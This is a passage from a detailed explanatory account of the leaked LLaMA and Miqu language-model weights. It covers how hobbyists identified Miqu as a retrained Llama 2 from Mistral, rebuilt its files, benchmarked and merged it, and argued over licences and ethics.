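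The lack of documented cases from 2023 doesn't rule out criminal use of the leaked model, because the victim of a phishing email sees only the text and can't tell whether LLaMA, ChatGPT or a person wrote it. On the available evidence, though, the prediction that LLaMA would lead to "loads" of phishing seems to have failed, at least for the months when LLaMA was the best model anyone could download.

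### Meta's defence and the Llama 2 licence

Meta neither denied the leak nor apologised for its policy. A spokesperson told Vice that the company had shared LLaMA as it had shared earlier models, and that "the current release strategy allows us to balance responsibility and openness". *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023), published in Fortune, reported that Meta would carry on with open research. But Stella Biderman, who directed the nonprofit AI laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that ignoring the terms of a good-faith release would make it "harder for people to release things".

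On 18 July 2023, four and a half months after the torrent, Meta published Llama 2 and let businesses use it free of charge. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, and a policy attached to the licence banned certain uses. Because of these restrictions, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, objects to the label in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*. Llama 2 was still open enough for what most companies and hobbyists wanted to do with it.

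People often say that the leak caused this change, which is plausible and fits the timing. Within a month, the leak had shown how much outsiders would build on Meta's model without pay. It had also shown that an application form wouldn't keep the weights private, so Meta gave up little control by dropping it. Businesses also needed permission to use the model, which the torrent couldn't provide. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison had predicted on 11 March that LLaMA would remain mostly a proof of concept unless Meta relaxed its terms.

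Meta was heading towards openness before the torrent. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases LLaMA to democratize access to large language AI models* (2023) quotes Zuckerberg as saying on the day of the announcement that "Meta is committed to this open model of research". Meta had also started training Llama 2 in January, so the leak can't explain why there was a second model. It could still have affected Llama 2's licence, because Zuckerberg was talking about researchers, and a company can choose a model's terms long after training begins. Meta's takedown notices in March suggest that it hadn't yet given up on restricting LLaMA, though it could have defended the old terms while planning new ones.

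Meta also had a commercial motive. The senators' letter mentions that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's success. Meta sold advertising rather than access to a model, so with or without a leak, it had less to lose than OpenAI from giving one away. Its policy has continued to shift. Willison (2026) welcomed the company "back in the open weights game" when it released its Muse Glimmer model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with fewer conditions than Llama's.

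The leak probably made it easier for Meta to choose a permissive licence for Llama 2. Showing that the leak caused that choice would require evidence from inside Meta that the company had planned to keep the model for researchers and changed its mind after March. Without such evidence, the causal claim rests mostly on the order of events.

The new terms ended the need for delta weights, so Vicuna's makers could publish the complete model when they rebuilt their chatbot on Llama 2 that summer.

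## Miqu, January 2024: how the file appeared and was identified

Miqu was also based on Llama 2, although almost nobody outside Mistral knew that when the files appeared. In late January 2024 an anonymous uploader published a language model called miqu-1-70b without saying who had trained it. Hobbyists argued about its origin for three days, until Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that his company had made it. They had to work out what Miqu was, whereas people had known what the LLaMA files were supposed to be and only had to check them against Meta's.

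The obvious candidate was Mistral Medium. Mistral had given away Mistral 7B and Mixtral, but in December 2023 it also opened a paid service with Mistral Medium, a stronger model that Willison described as "currently closed". Second State (2024), which makes software for running models, recalls that Mistral introduced the model as a prototype still under testing. On 10 January, LMSYS, which ranks chatbots by users' votes, announced that Mistral Medium had reached the level of Anthropic's Claude.

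### From Hugging Face to Mensch's statement

A new Hugging Face account called miqudev uploaded three quantized files "on or about January 28", according to VentureBeat, though Second State's description implies a date a day or two earlier. The listing for miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* gives their sizes as 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 GB, or about 3, 4.8 and 5.7 bits per weight for a model with 69 billion weights. The uploader never published the full 16-bit version, which would take 138 GB, although one user started a thread called "Please upload the full model first".

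On the same day, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan. VentureBeat thought the poster might have been miqudev. The discussion soon spread to Reddit, X and LinkedIn. A commenter on Slashdot's story *Mistral Confirms New Open Source AI Model Nearing GPT-4 Performance* complained that 4chan's thread on local models learns of such things days before the press does.

Discord users were discussing the files by 28 January. AI News' *RWKV "Eagle" v5* (2024), a newsletter issue summarising discussions in 20 Discord servers on 27 and 28 January, describes Miqu as possibly "a leak or distillation of Mistral-Medium (not proven either way)". A language model wrote the summaries, so they are better evidence of what people were discussing than of their exact words. In the server for LM Studio, a program for running models at home, one user reported a leak of Mistral Medium but wasn't sure it was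 genuine. Others warned that a stranger's file might be poisoned, meaning deliberately trained to misbehave. In Mistral's own server, a user asked where to find Mistral Medium's weights and learned that they were still closed.

By 30 January a hobbyist known as 152334H had published a dequantized copy, according to Featherless' *152334H/miqu-1-70b-sf* (2024). Testers posted high scores for Miqu on X that day and the next, and Mensch made his statement there on 31 January.

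### Leak, stunt or imitation

Hobbyists had three main explanations. Someone with access to Mistral's files might have leaked Mistral Medium. Mistral might have published the model anonymously as a publicity stunt. Or an outsider might have used distillation, training Llama 2 on answers from Mistral's paid service, much as the Stanford team had trained Alpaca on answers from an OpenAI model.

Tests of the model could help identify who had trained it, but they could not show whether its release was a leak or a stunt. That depended on who had published the file and whether Mistral had agreed, and the file could be exactly the same in either case.

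According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, the stunt theory rested on Mistral's unexplained Mixtral torrent of December. Mistral had posted that link from its own Twitter account, and the torrent contained the complete model, whereas Miqu came from an unknown account on Hugging Face and only in reduced form. One X user, Mike Soylu, wrote, apparently as a joke, "Not a torrent leak so obviously fake". These differences made a stunt less likely, though a company staging a leak would have had good reason to avoid its usual method.

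### The name and the prompt format

Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, asked on LinkedIn whether "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized". The guess fits Mensch's later description of the files. The name was weak evidence at the time, because someone passing off an imitation as a Mistral model would also have chosen a name that hinted at Mistral. The name also sounds like that of the anime singer Hatsune Miku, so it may have been partly a joke.

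The uploader's description told users to write prompts in Mistral's format. A chat model is trained with markers that show where the user's request begins and ends, and it usually answers worse if the markers are wrong. If Miqu worked best with Mistral's markers, it had probably been trained with them. But Mistral had published the format, and an outsider training Llama 2 on Mistral's answers could easily have used it too, so the format was no evidence against such an imitation. It was only weak evidence against an ordinary Llama 2 fine-tune, because Meta's format for Llama 2's chat models used similar markers.

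### What the file's structure showed

An X user called nisten examined the weights and announced that the model was a Mixtral, with 80 layers and eight "experts". (Experts are alternative blocks of weights within a layer, and Mixtral uses two of them for each token.) The file was labelled "llama", but nisten pointed out that a Mixtral-style model made at home had the same label. nisten then withdrew the claim as a "False alarm" and suggested that someone had built the model by duplicating and widening the layers of another model. Mensch's account is inconsistent with both explanations.

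Miqu has 80 layers and 69 billion parameters, the same as the largest version of Llama 2. This made Llama 2 a likely ancestor but didn't prove it, since a developer can train a new model from scratch with the same dimensions. A GGUF file also includes the tokenizer's vocabulary, the list of words and word parts that the model can read and write. A match with Llama 2's vocabulary would have strengthened the case, but it would not have shown who did the later training, because anyone who retrains Llama 2 normally keeps its tokenizer.

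Mistral had used Meta's weights, so this evidence did not rule out a Mistral model. It had at first seemed to favour an imitation because Mistral had built its reputation on its own models, while hobbyists usually started from Meta's.

The amount of text the model could handle at once was more helpful for identifying it. Llama 2 was designed for about 4,000 tokens. PromptLayer's *miqu-1-70b*, a summary of the uploader's description, gives Miqu's limit as 32,000, the same as the limit on Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 1.0* (2023) page. The uploader also told users not to change the model's position settings. Models of this type track word order by rotating some of their internal numbers by an angle that depends on each token's position. A setting called the base controls how fast those angles change, and a higher base, which Miqu had, helps the model handle longer texts. That same weekend, users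 in the Discord server of Nous Research, a group that trains open models, were asking why Mistral had raised the base in one of its 7-billion-parameter models.

Extending Llama 2's context limit eightfold while keeping good results requires further training on long texts. This is expensive for a model of this size, so the longer limit was evidence against a quick imitation by a hobbyist. A well-funded outsider could still have done it, since the method was public and Meta had raised the same setting in its Code Llama models.

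### Why similar answers could not settle it

Members of the Nous Research server compared Miqu's answers and translations with those of Mistral Medium. Some similarity was to be expected if Miqu was a leak, but also if it was an imitation, because distillation trains one model to answer like another. Mistral's service had been open for seven weeks, which was long enough to collect Mistral Medium's answers and train a model on them.

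Evidence can favour one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. This is Bayes' rule, which for two explanations has a simple form:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if leaked ÷ chance of the evidence if imitated)

Suppose, for illustration, that a tester thinks a leak and an imitation are equally likely. The tester expects a leaked model to give answers similar to Mistral Medium's 90 per cent of the time, and an imitation to do so 80 per cent of the time. Finding similar answers then raises the probability of a leak from 50 per cent to about 53 per cent. More such comparisons add little, because an imitation that resembles Mistral Medium on the first ten prompts will probably resemble it on the next ten too.

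An exact match, like the one hobbyists had looked for in the Asuka test, would have been much stronger evidence. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to set the temperature to zero, so that the program always picks the highest-scoring token. Two copies of a model should then write almost the same text. But Miqu's weights were quantized, and the small rounding errors can change which of two closely scored tokens is picked, after which the rest of the answer can differ too. A real leak could therefore fail the test, though long word-for-word matches on many new prompts would have been hard to explain as imitation.

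The refusals were ambiguous for the same reason. One Slashdot commenter who had tried Miqu called it a middling model "with the refusal dial turned up to 11". This could point to a company's product, since hobbyists tend to train refusals out of their models, but a model trained on answers from a company's model will also learn its refusals unless the trainer removes them from the data first.

### The scores

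Miqu drew the most attention for its benchmark results. On 30 January an X user called N8 Programs reported a score of 83.5 on EQ-Bench, which tests how well a model judges the feelings of characters in a dialogue. TechBriefly's *Mistral Medium leak unveils Miqu 70b and Mistral 70b* (2024) quotes the post, in which N8 Programs said that Miqu had beaten Mistral Medium and every other model except GPT-4. N8 Programs had run the test at home on the 4-bit file.

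The next day anton, another X user, reported results on two more tests. In MT-Bench, the model answers a series of questions, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 judges the answers. HumanEval contains 164 short programming problems and checks each answer by running it. A summary on the AI News website also lists a score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and a second EQ-Bench result, but doesn't name the testers.

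| Test | Result for Miqu | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| EQ-Bench | 83.5 out of 100 | N8 Programs, quoted by TechBriefly |
| EQ-Bench | 84.5 out of 100 | Unnamed tester, in AI News |
| MT-Bench | Just behind Mistral Medium | anton, quoted by Second State |
| HumanEval | About 61 per cent | anton, quoted by Second State |
| MMLU | 74 per cent | Unnamed tester, in AI News |
| German data protection exams | 17 of 18 questions right | Unnamed tester, in TechBriefly |

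Miqu did less well on the German exams, which were multiple-choice tests from professional training courses. Mixtral, GPT-4 and two hobbyist models answered all 18 questions correctly, while Miqu missed one and did not follow an instruction to reply only "OK" when it received information. One wrong answer is too small a gap to rank the models, but the result is a reason not to treat Miqu as second only to GPT-4 in general. N8 Programs had supported that broader claim by noting that EQ-Bench scores closely track MMLU scores (a correlation of 0.97), but even with a correlation that high across a group of models, a single model can do much better on one test than on the other.

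Second State tested the models with a riddle that asks how many apples someone has now if they have five today and ate three last week. Miqu answered correctly, even when run from the smallest file, while Mistral 7B got it wrong. Mixtral also answered correctly, so the riddle could not be used to identify Miqu.

High scores showed that Miqu was good but did not establish that Mistral had trained it. Distillation can pass on some of the original model's skill along with its style, and further training can raise a score in other ways. Scores can also rise because the test questions were in the training data. The model card *Senku 70B Full GGUF* on Hugging Face reports an EQ-Bench score of 84.89 for a hobbyist's derivative of Miqu. People sometimes mistakenly cite that number, which is higher than either score in the table, for Miqu itself.

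The MMLU score was the hardest to reconcile with the imitation theory. Meta had reported about 69 for the original 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and training on a modest number of chat answers was unlikely to add enough knowledge to raise that by five points. Training on a large body of new text could, but that requires far more computing power than most hobbyists have. The result therefore suggested a well-equipped developer, but it did not show which one.

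Miqu scored higher than Mistral Medium on EQ-Bench, which did not quite fit the theory that it was a leaked copy of that model. A quantized copy should have scored about the same or slightly lower. The gap could have come from different test settings or from a difference between the models. People who presented the result as a sign that Miqu was Mistral Medium overlooked the second possibility.

### What Mensch confirmed

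Mensch wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model" that Mistral had trained and "distributed quite openly". To start working with a few customers quickly, Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its whole computing cluster. Mensch added that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, had finished on the day Mistral 7B came out.

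That was 27 September 2023, about ten weeks after Meta released Llama 2 and four months before the leak. The word "pretraining" also suggests that Mistral did much more than adjust Llama 2's style with a few thousand examples, which would explain why Miqu scored so far above Llama 2 on MMLU.

Miqu was both a leaked Mistral model and a retrained Llama 2, though some hobbyists had treated these as alternatives. Both the evidence for Llama 2 in the file's structure and the clues pointing to Mistral were correct.

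Mensch's statement is the best evidence for where Miqu came from. He was in a position to know, and Mistral's watermark may have given the company a way to check that outsiders lacked. He also had little reason to invent this story, since it revealed that Mistral, which sold its own models, had built one of them on Meta's and that a customer's employee had leaked it. Mistral could have denied a connection or said nothing. Still, Mensch published no proof and did not name the customer, so his word is the only evidence of who leaked the files.

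He also proposed an edit to the model's description on Hugging Face, with the note "Might consider attribution", and the uploader, miqudev, accepted it. VentureBeat mistakenly describes the edit as a comment. The request makes sense only if Mistral regarded the model as its own work.

### What the statement left open

Mensch did not mention Mistral Medium, and his words fit at least three possibilities. Miqu could have been the model that Mistral first sold under that name, an earlier checkpoint of it, or a separate model that Mistral later replaced with Mistral Medium. The dates don't settle which is right, because Mistral had eleven weeks between the end of Miqu's pretraining and the launch of Mistral Medium, enough time to improve the old model or train another.

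Several accounts nevertheless treated the matter as settled. AI News ran the headline "Miqu confirmed to be an early Mistral-medium checkpoint". This may well be true, since Miqu had the same context limit as Mistral Medium and came close to it on MT-Bench, but Mensch did not confirm it. In the same summary, AI News wrote that he had confirmed the benchmark results, although his statement contains none. Second State wrote that many people saw the statement as a subtle confirmation, then called the model "miqu-1-70b, aka mistral medium". The Senku model card qualified the claim with "allegedly".

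Mensch had called the model old and had neither released it under an open-source licence nor compared it with GPT-4, but Slashdot reported in its headline that Mistral had confirmed a "New Open Source AI Model Nearing GPT-4 Performance". The comparison came from hobbyists' EQ-Bench scores. Mensch had also written that Mistral had "made good progress since", and VentureBeat speculated from this that the company might be about to match or beat GPT-4 with a future model.

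Mensch also didn't say whether the employee and miqudev were the same person, or how the uploader came to have three versions. The customer may have received all three from Mistral, or may have had only the largest, and someone else may have used it to make the smaller ones. llama.cpp can do this with some further loss of quality.

Mistral AI retired Mistral Medium 1.0 on 16 June 2025. On the page listing the model, the company doesn't mention Miqu or Llama 2, but it invites readers to get in touch for access to the weights. Anyone who obtained them could compare them directly with the leaked files to find out how closely the two models are related.

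## Miqu after identification: rebuilt files, derivatives and Mistral's response

Hobbyists started building on Miqu before Mensch had confirmed where it came from. They had to work from quantized files because only those had leaked. Most of the later models started from the largest of the three files on miqudev's page, a 48.8 GB file, because it was the most precise.

### What the rounding removed

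Even the largest file averages about 5.7 bits per weight, and llama.cpp stores most weights in a file of this type as 5-bit numbers.

Five bits can distinguish 32 values. Suppose the weights in one block run from −0.080 to 0.075. Thirty-two evenly spaced values across that range are 0.005 apart, and the program stores each weight as a number of steps from the bottom. A weight of 0.0312 lies 22.24 steps up, so the program stores 22. A program that later reads the file turns this back into a weight:

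−0.080 + 22 × 0.005 = 0.030

Every weight between 0.0275 and 0.0325 is restored as 0.030, because the file doesn't record the original values. To dequantize the file, a program does this calculation for all 69 billion weights and writes the results as 16-bit numbers. The new file is nearly three times as large, but each block still has at most 32 different values.

Hobbyists needed the larger file anyway, because their tools for training and merging expected 16-bit weights in the format of PyTorch, a free machine-learning library, and couldn't work on GGUF files. The extra bits also preserve small changes. If training moves a weight from 0.030 to 0.031, a 5-bit file with steps of 0.005 rounds it back to 0.030 and the change is lost. At 16 bits, neighbouring values near 0.03 are only about 0.000015 apart, so the change is kept. Merging benefits in the same way, because most of the averages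 it produces fall between the 5-bit file's steps.

### The two PyTorch copies

alpindale, in *miqu-1-70b-pytorch*, published the first PyTorch version as a file of 48.8 GB. alpindale also uploaded one of 41.4 GB. These are the sizes of two of the leaked files, so alpindale seems to have repackaged the quantized numbers without expanding them. distantquant, in *Improved quant*, a thread on alpindale's page, pointed users to a better copy by 152334H. A comment there asked why alpindale's file wasn't 140 GB, as a true 16-bit version would be.

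The first copy also had its numbers in the wrong order. Doctor-Shotgun, in *Conversion script*, asked 152334H about "permutations on the attention tensors". A tensor is a table of numbers, and the attention tensors help the model work out which earlier tokens matter for the next one. The model tracks word order by rotating pairs of these numbers, but llama.cpp and Hugging Face's Transformers library pair them differently. In a group of eight, llama.cpp pairs the first number with the second, while Transformers pairs the first with the fifth. Rows that Transformers keeps in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 must be in the order 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, 7, 4, 8 for llama.cpp. Converting a file in either direction therefore requires rearranging the rows. Otherwise every weight has the right value, but the program rotates the wrong pairs and the model can produce gibberish.

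The second copy, made from the 48.8 GB file, was the true 16-bit version. In *miqu-1-70b-sf*, 152334H described its shapes as "rotated less wrongly" than alpindale's. In *Conversion to pytorch*, alpindale thanked 152334H for "the fix" and hoped that training and merging would now work. 152334H warned that the conversion script worked only for models with the same dimensions as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

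As a check, 152334H asked both the new copy and the leaked 5-bit file for "eloquent high camp prose about a cute catgirl". The first 22 words of the two answers are identical. Then one describes a creature "of such enchanting allure" and the other a creature "so enchantingly adorable", and the texts differ from there on. Small rounding differences can cause this divergence, but a copy with scrambled attention tables would almost certainly not have matched for 22 words.

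### How the 16-bit copy scored

152334H ran several benchmarks on the copy, and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, tested it separately.

| Test | 152334H's result | Leaderboard's result |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (questions in 57 subjects) | 74.0 | 75.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70.4 | 67.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 86.9 | 88.6 |
| Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 79.9 | 85.3 |
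| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 78.8 | Not tested |
| ARC (school science) | Not tested | 73.0 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | Not tested | 69.4 |

The leaderboard's scores on three of the shared tests were higher, probably because its prompts included five or ten solved examples, while 152334H's included none except in GSM8K. The MMLU result is probably the 74 per cent that AI News had listed without naming a tester. The model's accuracy on MMLU varied widely by subject. It answered 94 per cent of the questions on high-school government and politics correctly, but only 41 per cent of those on abstract algebra.

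The software also reported a 12-point margin of error for the MMLU score, which 152334H couldn't explain. With about 14,000 questions, the margin should be around 0.4 points, so the software almost certainly miscalculated the margin rather than the score.

A later version of the leaderboard gave the same copy an average of 28.8, compared with 76.6 on the old one, because the new tests were harder and the scores were rescaled so that guessing earned about zero.

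None of these results shows how much quality Miqu lost in quantization, because hobbyists never had the 16-bit original for comparison. Some blamed rounding during quantization for later problems. In *Error during EXL2 Quants*, FluffyKaeloky couldn't convert a model trained from Miqu into another quantized format. The model's maker found layers that gave infinite values in tests and guessed that "some piece are broken" because the 16-bit weights came from a 5-bit file. Rounding moves a weight by at most half a quantization step and shouldn't produce infinities by itself, so the fault may be elsewhere in the conversion.

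Others made new quantized files directly from miqudev's. *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat* is a set of smaller versions made with an importance matrix, a record of which weights matter most when the model processes sample text. The quantizing program uses the matrix to keep the larger errors away from those weights. This reduces the damage from requantizing but can't undo the rounding already in miqudev's files. *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat* credits Mistral and praises Miqu's French.

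### Models trained further on Miqu

The first derivatives appeared almost at once. *MiquMaid v1 70B* (2024), a listing by the model host Featherless, dates a fine-tune by two hobbyists, Undi and IkariDev, to 31 January, the day after 152334H's copy appeared and the day of Mensch's statement. The pair described it as a quick run to test how well Miqu responded to further training.

Training all 69 billion weights takes far more memory than most hobbyists have. Many of them train an adapter, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a compact correction to some of the tables:

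new table = original table + (tall, thin table × short, wide table)

Multiplying an 8,192-by-16 table by a 16-by-8,192 table produces a correction for a whole square table with 8,192 rows and columns. The two smaller tables have about 262,000 numbers between them, 1/256 of the square's roughly 67 million. By April 2025 Hugging Face listed 13 adapters and 25 fine-tunes of 152334H's copy.

ShinojiResearch released Senku, a fine-tune of Miqu, both as a complete model and as a separate set of changes (*Senku-70B-Full*). It recommended the separate changes to people who already had Miqu, to save bandwidth. Vicuna's makers had published only their changes to avoid distributing Meta's weights, but ShinojiResearch distributed the leaked weights as well.

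Senku's benchmark scores depended on the prompt format. With Mistral's prompt markers, it scored 84.89 on EQ-Bench and 77.18 on GSM8K. With a different set of markers, called ChatML, its EQ-Bench score rose to 85.09, but its GSM8K score fell to 71.04, a drop nearly as large as Senku's gain over Miqu. ShinojiResearch recommended ChatML anyway, partly because it fixed a fault that kept the model from ending its answers.

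### Bigger models from repeated layers

Some hobbyists made Miqu larger without training it further. Each layer of the model takes in a list of 8,192 numbers for every token and outputs a list of the same length, usually with modest changes to the numbers, so a layer can accept the output of a layer that did not come directly before it in training. The hobbyists therefore stacked copies of layers into a deeper model, which they called a "frankenmerge".

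wolfram, in *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, gives the full recipe for one. The new model runs Miqu's layers 0 to 39, then 20 to 59, then 40 to 79. Each of the three blocks has 40 layers, so the result has 120 instead of 80, and layers 20 to 59 each run twice. Miqu has about 0.86 billion weights per layer, which gives the new model about 103 billion.

wolfram made a 120-billion-parameter version of Miqu by the same method, and then a mixture called miquliz. wolfram, in *miquliz-120b-GGUF*, alternates layers from Miqu with layers from lzlv, another hobbyist model with the same dimensions:

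| Block | Taken from | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Miqu | 0–15 |
| 2 | lzlv | 8–23 |
| 3 | Miqu | 17–31 |
| 4 | lzlv | 25–39 |
| 5 | Miqu | 33–47 |
| 6 | lzlv | 41–55 |
| 7 | Miqu | 49–63 |
| 8 | lzlv | 57–71 |
| 9 | Miqu | 65–79 |

This makes 137 layers, 76 of them from Miqu. Miqu's layers 16, 32, 48 and 64 are missing, possibly by accident. The merging program leaves out the last layer of each range, but the recipe, which wolfram took from an earlier merge called Goliath, seems to be written as if that layer were included.

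Stacking layers to make a taller model adds no knowledge that the source models lacked, and the result needs more memory and runs more slowly. Most tests of whether it writes better were informal. In *Performance*, a thread on the page for the 120-billion-parameter Miqu, a user called ChuckMcSneed, who had compared more than 80 models, reported that this was the second, after ChatGPT, to pass every part of a test of stylised writing. It still repeated itself, refused some requests and sometimes failed at poems. ChuckMcSneed found that miquliz refused less and stayed coherent at 17,000 tokens, though it lost marks for wordiness.

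wolfram had a separate set of tests, including the German data protection exams that Miqu had taken in January. ChuckMcSneed put the models that both had tested into one table and found no correlation between the two sets of results. The two testers were measuring different things, as ChuckMcSneed pointed out. For anyone choosing a model, it meant that a high place in one ranking was little guide to the other. Neither tester compared the taller models with Miqu on enough questions to show that repeating layers helps in general.

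### Midnight-Miqu and use up to 2026

The most popular of these derivatives, to judge by the available download counts, is Midnight-Miqu, a model for role-play and stories by a hobbyist called sophosympatheia. *Midnight Miqu 70B v1.0* (2024) dates the first version to 29 February and describes it as a merge of 152334H's copy with sophosympatheia's earlier model, Midnight Rose. The method is called SLERP. It treats each model's weights as an arrow and moves along the arc between the two arrows instead of the straight line:

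merged weights = (sin((1 − *t*)θ) × A + sin(*t*θ) × B) ÷ sin θ

Here θ is the angle between the arrows, and *t* sets how far the merge moves from A towards B. If two arrows of length 1 are at right angles, their plain average has a length of 0.71, while the SLERP midpoint keeps a length of 1. When the angle is small, as it may be for two descendants of Llama 2, SLERP gives nearly the same result as a plain average.

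Version 1.5 followed on 11 March. According to *Midnight Miqu 70B v1.5* (2024), sophosympatheia merged the first version with a model called Tess, using a method called DARE. The merging program calculates how each model differs from a common base, here 152334H's copy of Miqu. It sets a random share of the differences to zero, enlarges the others to compensate, and adds them to the base. If it drops nine in ten, for example, it multiplies the rest by ten.

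Hugging Face shows how often people downloaded a model in the previous month. These counts come from copies of its pages saved on different dates:

| Model | Downloads in a month | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight-Miqu 70B v1.5 | About 6,570 | February 2025 |
| Midnight-Miqu 70B v1.0 | 841 | February 2025 |
| Midnight-Miqu 103B v1.0 | 211 | February 2025 |
| 152334H's 16-bit copy | 354 | April 2025 |
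| Miqu 103B, quantized | 28 | August 2026 |
| miquliz 120B, quantized | 5 | August 2026 |

The Midnight-Miqu figures come from sophosympatheia's collection page, *Midnight Miqu* (2024). A year after the leak, thousands of downloads a month was a lot for a hobbyist's merge of a model that already had better successors. The figures don't show how many people used the merge, because one person can download a file several times and the count excludes anyone who got a quantized copy from another page.

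Many people used these models without downloading them. spuuntries offered a quantized MiquMaid, *miqumaid-v1-70b-gguf*, on the hosting service Replicate, where users had run it 14,100 times by September 2024. unluckyton (2024) asked in *Anyone hosting this on a service* where to find Midnight-Miqu online, and sophosympatheia named a hosting company.

Midnight-Miqu was still on offer in 2026. In August, Puter, which gives app developers access to AI models, had instructions for calling version 1.5. Featherless hosts the original and a second upload, *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.5* (2026), dated 23 April. The listing names the uploader, dchh88, as the creator, although sophosympatheia had published the recipe two years earlier. It also reports an average of 25.2 on the newer leaderboard, lower than the 28.8 of the Miqu copy sophosympatheia started from. Midnight-Miqu scores higher than that copy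 on following instructions (61.2 against 51.8) but lower on general knowledge. These listings show that hosts thought the model worth keeping, but not how many customers asked for it.

### Licences on files nobody had the right to license

miqudev published Miqu without a licence. An unofficial mirror of the page preserves a thread in which users asked for one. One warned that without it the checkpoint was "proprietary by default". Another asked Mensch to release the model properly, since volunteers could do most of the other work but couldn't afford to pretrain a competitive model.

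Only Mistral could have granted such a licence, and because the model was a retrained Llama 2, Meta's terms might have applied too. Hobbyists nevertheless put a wide range of licences on their derivatives. MiquMaid's makers chose a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. ShinojiResearch gave up all rights in Senku's changes, which were its own work. *ECE TW3 JRGL V1* (2024), by two engineering students, Louis Garcia and Matthieu Jollard, merges Senku with 152334H's copy. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use, although the students did not own the model.

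152334H's own licence was the strangest. It copies a standard open-source licence that lets people "use, copy, modify, merge", but changes the last item to "NOT merge". It also bans two merging programs by name. In *Performance*, one user guessed that Mistral had asked for the clause, and another pointed out that it was easy to get round by dequantizing miqudev's files again. 152334H had acknowledged that the ban "cannot be applied retroactively". wolfram, who had made the 120-billion-parameter merge before the change, thought the licence meaningless anyway because, in wolfram's view, nobody can hold copyright in weights (a disputed legal claim). In April 2025 Hugging Face listed 50 merges of the model.

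Miqu's derivatives carried these licence labels partly because Hugging Face's leaderboard required them. In *152334H/miqu-1-70b-sf marked as private or deleted*, TNTOutburst noticed that the leaderboard showed the 16-bit copy as gone. A member of the leaderboard's staff explained that they hide any model whose description has no licence tag. The staff wanted the tag added and did not object to the leak. In *Performance*, a user who couldn't submit wolfram's merge for the same reason suggested the licence "other", and wolfram was willing to use it. A licence on a Miqu derivative may therefore have been added only to meet the leaderboard's requirement.

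Some makers were more frank. In a notice for miquliz, wolfram told users that the model was based on "a leaked asset" and had no licence. A warning from sophosympatheia, reproduced in *sophosympatheia Midnight Miqu 70B v1.5 GGUF*, restricted all models made from Miqu to personal use and left the legal risk to the user. That warning fits poorly with directing people to a company that hosted the model.

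### The argument over right and wrong

On miqudev's page, a user filed a report titled *Ethical issue(s)* and asked Hugging Face to remove the files unless the uploader explained where they came from. The user argued that Mistral deserved respect for the models it had given away, and that leaving a leak online would set "a dangerous precedent" and discourage other companies from contributing. In a separate report with the same title on 152334H's page, BarraHome wrote, "Stolen from Mistral, this can't be allowed to happen," but closed the report the same day.

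Most replies to the first report opposed removal, and several were jokes. One user promised to upload the files again if Hugging Face deleted them, and another was already sharing them by torrent. In a long reply, one user conceded that the ethical, copyright and security concerns were legitimate but argued that the model was too important for a company to lock away and that people could learn from studying it. Another user pointed out that Mistral didn't seem to mind and asked Hugging Face's staff to contact the company before removing anything.

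These replies mix the claim that removal would fail with the claim that the upload was right. The first is probably correct, but it doesn't prove the second. One commenter did offer a moral argument based on consequences, saying that Llama 2 would not exist without the LLaMA leak. The evidence for that is thin, since Meta was already training Llama 2 before the torrent appeared.

wolfram made a more general case on the page for the 103-billion-parameter merge. Companies train their models on everyone's writing, mostly without asking, so the public that supplied the material should have free access to the result. The argument has force against a company that objects to copying while having copied others' work itself. But it would justify leaking any commercial model, whatever the risk, and it doesn't excuse the customer's employee, whose employer had received the files in confidence. wolfram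 didn't treat Mistral as an opponent. The same page credits the company and urges readers, between rows of stars, to use its newer official models.

The report's warning about precedent also needs correcting. The leaked weights came from an early customer rather than an open release, so the natural lesson for a company was to be more careful about giving weights to early customers, not to stop publishing models, and Mistral continued to publish them.

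### Mistral's restraint

Mensch's proposed edit to miqudev's description, "Might consider attribution", seems to have been a joke. A later copy of the description, *miqu 70b*, has the words "Leaked from" above a huge letter M made of text characters, evidently for Mistral. Immediately after miqudev accepted the edit, the page's file list showed the description at 8.5 kilobytes. The instructions for using the model take up well under one, so the drawing was probably Mensch's work.

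VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* noted that the CEO hadn't demanded a takedown, and The Decoder thought the company had no plans to remove the model. Mistral is not known to have sent a takedown notice. miqudev's three files were still on Hugging Face in April 2025, the discussion threads were there that November, and the unofficial mirror's copy from May 2026 suggests that the page was still up then. The page's survival is imperfect evidence that Mistral never complained, since a copy of LLaMA also stayed up after Meta's complaints. But miqudev's page was the best-known source for Miqu, so Mistral would have named it first in any complaint.

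Mensch didn't explain this restraint, so the reasons can only be inferred. Takedowns would have been futile, as the hobbyists promised, but Meta sent notices over LLaMA even though it was just as impossible to recall. Meta and Anlatan also both sent notices about weights without waiting for a court to decide whether the law protects them, which weakens wolfram's theory that Mistral had no copyright to enforce. Mistral's position was somewhat weaker than theirs because it had started from Meta's weights, but it could still have asked for the files to be removed.

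The model's age is a better explanation. LLaMA was Meta's newest language model and less than two weeks old when Meta began to complain. Mensch called Miqu old, and Mistral announced a stronger model, Mistral Large, on 26 February, less than four weeks after his statement. Customers who wanted Mistral's best model would soon have had little reason to prefer the leaked one.

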